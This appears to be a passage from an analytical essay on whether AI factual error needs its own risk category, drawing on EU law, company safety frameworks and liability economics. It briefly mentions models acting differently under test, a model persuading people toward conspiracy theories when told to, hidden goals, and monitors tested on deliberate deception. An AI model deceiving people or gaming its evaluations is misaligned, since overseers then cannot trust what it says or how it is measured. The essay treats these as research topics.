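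Psychologists had often assumed that such beliefs meet emotional needs and barely respond to evidence. The experiment suggests that many believers had just never met a patient opponent who knew the details of their case. Few people have the knowledge or time to do this, but an AI can do it for millions of people at once. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* goes further and argues that AI could improve society's thinking enough to help it avoid existential risks.

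The same ability can also strengthen false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) that GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against them. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation undid the new beliefs. Truth may therefore have some advantage in these conversations if whoever runs the AI requires it to be accurate.

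Whoever runs it must also be able to tell what is true. Forethought lists "epistemic misalignment" among the two biggest risks of its own proposal, because many questions have no settled answers that could be used to train or test an AI. The conspiracy experiment avoided this problem because its topics were well documented and a human fact-checker could still judge the AI's claims. Without such a person, nobody could have told whether the AI was correcting mistakes or fluently making new ones.

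Institutions could test whether they still have such people. Airports already test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. A hospital or an intelligence agency could similarly add known errors to a small share of its AI's answers, under supervision so that nobody acts on them, and record how many its staff catch. In the terms of the thought experiment, this would give an estimate of *r*, the rate at which people discover errors, and the AI's own tests would give ε. If *r* were falling faster than ε, hidden errors would build up even as the AI became more accurate.

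## Whether error needs a risk category of its own

Whether error has its own risk category matters in practice because organisations often use a list of risks to decide what to fund. A risk on the list gets a budget, a test and a person in charge, while anything else has to compete for what is left. For example, a hospital could plant known errors among its AI's answers and count how many the staff catch, but somebody has to decide that this test is worth the money.

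### Five tests for a category

A risk category is useful if it helps people prevent harm they would otherwise miss. It works best when the harms in it have a distinct cause and distinct remedies, when somebody is responsible for them, when researchers can measure them, and when they are large enough to matter.

| Test | Epistemic reliability | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct cause | Mostly: missing facts, habits of guessing, bad sources | Yes: a person's intent | Mostly: a system's goals, though people can also bring it about |
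| Distinct remedies | Yes: abstention, better sources, independent checks | Yes: refusals, bans, screening | Yes: monitoring, containment, shutdown |
| Someone responsible | Unclear: developer, provider and user share it | Yes: the person who meant the harm | Mostly: the developer or operator |
| A way to measure it | Good where the right answers are known | Partial: testers can measure ability but not intent | Poor: a system may behave differently in a test |
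| Harm large enough | Possibly large in total, but catastrophe is plausible in few settings | Yes | Yes, if people lose control for good |

The entry on cause is open to dispute because errors have several causes, and Shah and colleagues would class some habits of guessing as misalignment. But none of these causes requires a malicious user or a system with its own goals. Without either, models would still get birthdays wrong when those dates were missing from their training data. Loss of control also has mixed causes, and it is still treated as a category.

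Error passes the test of remedies more clearly. Rewarding abstention makes a model guess less but does nothing to stop a campaigner who wants to lie. Some precautions do serve several categories. For example, requiring a person to approve every payment an agent makes protects against an agent that is mistaken, hijacked or misaligned.

Responsibility for errors is harder to assign. In *Mata v. Avianca* the judge fined the lawyers and their firm, not OpenAI, whereas manufacturers had to recall their faulty medical devices. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may have nobody to hold responsible. This lack of clear responsibility could be an argument against a separate risk category, but it could also be a result of not having one. Drivers, carmakers and road engineers all contribute to car crashes, but their duties are fairly clear because governments have long treated road safety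 as a subject in its own right.

The case for giving error its own risk category is weakest on the size of the harm. The recorded harms are mostly small, and experts rate error as less likely to cause a catastrophe than weapons or misalignment. The argument that error could cause a catastrophe is strongest for war and dangerous research, which are a small part of what people use AI for.

### Harm without a villain

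Kinne, who described epistemic drift, argues that AI safety research overlooks systems that are steadily wrong without pursuing a goal. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a related argument about the law in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They look for four features in a systemic risk: large scale, harm to society beyond the sum of individual losses, effects that may be irreversible, and connections through which a failure can spread. They think hallucinations can have all four, for instance if false material erodes trust in the evidence that courts use. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, which seriously harmed him, but they would not call such cases systemic if they remain exceptional.

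The best argument for a separate category is that it would make someone responsible for noticing and tracking errors that nobody intended. Police look for the attacker after an attack, and a developer looks for a hidden goal after its agent misbehaves. An unintended false answer prompts neither investigation, so the same error can recur in thousands of places before anyone connects the reports.

However, many AI errors already get attention. Developers publish hallucination rates, Artificial Analysis ranks models by them, and courts punish lawyers who file invented cases. A field can also take harm seriously when nobody intended it, as air accident investigators do when they spend months on an accidental crash. The neglected errors are mainly those that show no sign of being wrong and those that many systems share. If a risk category covered all errors, most of its funding might go to the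 ones that companies are already trying to fix.

### What buyers and courts already punish

Shah and colleagues come closest to the view that error needs no category, since they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes. An economic argument supports them. A company whose chatbot misquotes prices will lose money and look for a better chatbot, so developers profit from reducing errors. But few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone else start a pandemic, because most of the victims would be strangers. People with limited time and money for AI safety should therefore work on the dangers that nobody profits from preventing.

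There is good evidence that reliability has commercial value. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents. A developer that solved these problems could presumably sell many more agents.

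But buyers only punish errors that they notice and that harm them. When a firm's hiring model wrongly rejects an applicant, the firm may never find out, and the applicant is not the customer. Buyers may also reward general performance over reliability. Claude Opus 5, for example, topped a general ranking despite hallucinating more than its predecessor. Casper and Mindermann themselves conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt these methods.

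Courts are also poor at deterring very large harms. Suppose a company's AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making an error that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company has only $50 billion in assets, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected liability is $50 million a year. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than $50 million a year to prevent an expected loss twenty times as large. The same is true of disasters from misuse or loss of control. The economic argument therefore works for most everyday errors but not for the rare ones that could cause a catastrophe.

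### A property that affects every other risk

Epistemic reliability can also be seen as a factor that raises or lowers every other risk. Yang and colleagues hold a version of this view about society's institutions, and Bengio applies it to machines in his proposal for a Scientist AI.

The argument gets stronger as people delegate more checking to AI. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests. Suppose AI reviewers screen for cyberattacks, sabotage by other agents and dangerous medical advice, and miss 10% of each. Reducing the miss rate to 5% would halve the number of each that get through. Counting only the direct harm from errors would leave out most of this benefit.

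One problem with this view is that reliability does not always reduce risk, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes is also more useful to an attacker. Another is that nobody may take charge of a problem that affects everyone's work. Poor lighting makes every kind of factory accident more likely, but a factory still needs someone responsible for the lighting. An error may also do harm without making another risk worse, for example if a patient dies because a chatbot misstated a dose.

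On balance, epistemic reliability is best treated as a property that affects other risks, though poor reliability also does some direct harm. Someone should be responsible for measuring reliability separately. The evidence does not yet justify listing unreliability beside biological weapons as a likely cause of catastrophe, except where people use AI for military decisions or dangerous research.

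### A source of risk in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union (EU) has come to a similar arrangement, partly unintentionally. Independent experts drafted its July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission. Developers can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. The code's rules on large-scale harm apply only to the most advanced models.

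The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the text of these rules. Signatories always have to assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs

The Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources as a possible source of systemic risk, separately from the risks themselves. A "lack of performance reliability" is in the same list. Hacker and colleagues write that the Code recognises hallucinations as a potential systemic risk, but they cite the list of risk sources.

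*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes risks from risk sources. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, while a risk source is something that can give rise to a risk, alone or together with other things. A wet floor is a risk source, and the corresponding risk is that someone slips and breaks a hip.

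A source of risk can still be important, since the Code's list of sources also includes the ability to carry out cyberattacks and misalignment with human intent. But these lead to risks that the Code names, cyberattack and loss of control, whereas hallucination has no obvious counterpart among the four named risks. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election has not strategically distorted anything. The missing risk would be something like "large-scale harm from false information or advice".

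Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes and false content, so a developer could decide that its model's errors qualify. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

Hacker and colleagues think the first condition is the main obstacle, because newer models usually hallucinate less than older ones. Under the reading of the law they consider most likely to prevail, a risk that older models also pose can still qualify if it is significantly greater in advanced models. This could be true of hallucination if people trust advanced models more. For example, if an older model gives false answers 20% of the time and people act on 5% of them, 1% of its answers mislead someone. If a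 newer model gives false answers only 5% of the time but people act on 40% of them, the figure rises to 2%. Hacker and colleagues call this "a narrow road" to recognition, and they would prefer to drop the restriction to the most advanced models.

For each of the four named risks, signatories to the Code have to define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then have to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they release the model. No such level exists for hallucination unless a developer concludes on its own that hallucination creates a systemic risk. Levels based on capability would also suit hallucination badly, since more capable models are often more accurate, but the Code allows other criteria for risks outside the four.

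Another part of the AI Act requires developers to manage the risks of AI in listed high-risk uses, and these risks can include hallucination. But Hacker and colleagues point out that many ordinary chatbots fall outside the list.

### Named consequences in the Digital Services Act

EU law on online platforms deals with error through its consequences. The *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A service counts as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced its technology is.

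The systemic risks covered by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require proof that an error was deliberate, or that only an advanced model could have made it. Hacker and colleagues argue that a hallucination about voting procedures falls under the protection of elections, and a false statement about a person under fundamental rights. They consider the DSA better at identifying systemic risk than the newer AI Act.

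In its 2024 guidelines on elections, the European Commission had already applied the DSA to hallucinations, warning that they can mislead voters. It recommended that very large services base AI answers about elections on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and check that quotations do not misrepresent those sources. It also recommended that they warn users about possible errors, set targets for factual accuracy and monitor the results. These measures form a short programme for epistemic reliability, but they are recommendations and cover only elections.

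Until recently, the DSA's strictest rules reached AI mainly when a large platform had built it into its service. That changed on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this status and its search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI will have to pay for an outside audit every year, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of a company's global revenue.

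The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it rests on the search function, although most people mainly use the chat, which does not always search the web. They see a case for treating the chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided. Models tend to make more errors without web search, so the law may apply less clearly to the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

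The two laws could also leave gaps. According to Hacker and colleagues, when a very large platform contains an AI model, EU law presumes that the platform's work under the DSA also meets the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. An error could be missed if the DSA assessment covers only how content spreads and nobody examines why the model produced it.

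Naming a risk does not guarantee that companies manage it well. The civil society groups Liberties and EPD examined how platforms had assessed risks to public debate and elections in the DSA reports of November 2025. Their report, *From First to Second Iteration*, found no substantive progress over the previous set. Outside scrutiny may help more. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its precautions are adequate.

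### The risks that companies track

Companies that develop the most advanced models also publish their own lists of dangers. Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, July 2026) compares the safety and compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta since 2023. An "orphan risk" is one that matters to society but a company's safety work is not set up to handle. Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks remain in the frameworks companies write for themselves: how measurable the risk is, how severe it is, how easily it can be audited, and how much addressing it would hurt the company competitively.

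OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is Maynard's main example. In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four risks, including persuasion, which had its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion because the framework was now meant only for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

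In May 2026 OpenAI brought back a similar risk, now called harmful manipulation, in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote this document to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, and described its work on manipulation as exploratory. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime, but regulators had begun to influence which risks were listed. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and the risks regulators select for it the "safety differential".

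After the removal, OpenAI continued to address persuasion by investigating influence campaigns, and its report on Dark Clark came from that work. But Maynard points out that such work is discretionary. OpenAI had published no threshold at which it would have to act, and there was no public record of how its commitments changed.

Other companies have made different choices. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Google and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code, so they have to assess manipulation for European regulators in any case. Maynard finds that most of the companies' voluntary frameworks still omit the risk, although companies describe it fluently where the law requires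 them to.

None of these frameworks gives ordinary factual error a category with its own thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI publish hallucination results for their models, but a bad result does not oblige them to delay a release. Maynard's filters may explain why. Error is easier to measure than manipulation, and an outsider can repeat the test, but error fails on severity. If false answers cost $100 each on average, a billion of them would do $100 billion of damage without any single one looking like an emergency.

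The teams that improve a company's products work on error every day, but they will mostly fix the errors that customers complain about. Errors that nobody notices produce no complaints and are too small for the safety team's framework, so they are the most likely to have no team responsible for them.

### What separate attention would change

*Reporting of reliability.* Developers could publish the same figures with every release: right answers, wrong answers, abstentions, and how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An outside tester should hold the original results, since OpenAI changed some of its published hallucination rates before restoring them. Asking 6,000 questions in five wordings, five times each, takes 150,000 answers, which would cost only $1,500 at one cent per answer. Keeping the questions new would cost more, since replacing all 6,000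 would take $300,000 if experts charged $50 for each one. Developers would also train their models to do well on whatever the report includes, so performance might improve less in real use than in the reported figures.

*Release thresholds.* A single error limit for all uses would make little sense, because error rates depend on how hard the questions are, and a model could meet the limit by declining to answer. Better thresholds would apply to particular uses, such as recommending drug doses, and would require a minimum number of right answers as well as a maximum number of wrong ones. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30,000 test answers without a serious error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 answers.

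Delaying a system until it meets a threshold can itself do harm. If the gap between AI and physicians in Microsoft's study held in hospitals, physicians working without the AI would misdiagnose about 470 more of every 1,000 very hard cases than the AI would. A threshold should therefore compare a system with what people would otherwise use, not with perfection.

The EU's Code already requires developers to report serious incidents whatever their cause, including honest errors as well as attacks. In the Future of Life Institute's text, a developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The developer must also investigate the root cause.

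Near misses get less attention. Signatories have to consider them in their own assessments, but have no deadline for reporting one by itself. An event like the false report about the Chinese ship, which ended without harm, could leave little trace in the reporting system. Giving error separate attention would mean recording near misses too, and noting whether the AI system lacked information, guessed or concealed something.

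Nobody could record every error. A service that gave 100 million answers a day and got 1% wrong would generate a million reports a day. A workable rule would cover only false answers that somebody relied on for a serious decision. Even this rule would have drawbacks, because investigators would need to read private conversations, and companies might avoid looking for errors that could lead to lawsuits. Aviation reduces the second problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially. The Code takes a small step in this direction by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

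Developers will fund most research that makes models more accurate, because customers will pay for accuracy. Public and charitable money would do more good if spent on problems that buyers rarely notice, such as errors that many models share, or the loss of skill among the people who check AI's work. Casper and Mindermann also call for tests that narrow the gap between measured reliability and reliability in real use.

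Money spent on these problems cannot fund work on misuse or loss of control, which could do more harm. The best projects therefore serve several purposes. Casper and Mindermann want methods for verifying oversight that developers have handed to AI, which they list under loss of control. Researchers could use a single experiment to test an AI monitor on a mixture of deliberate deceptions and honest mistakes and see which of each it misses.
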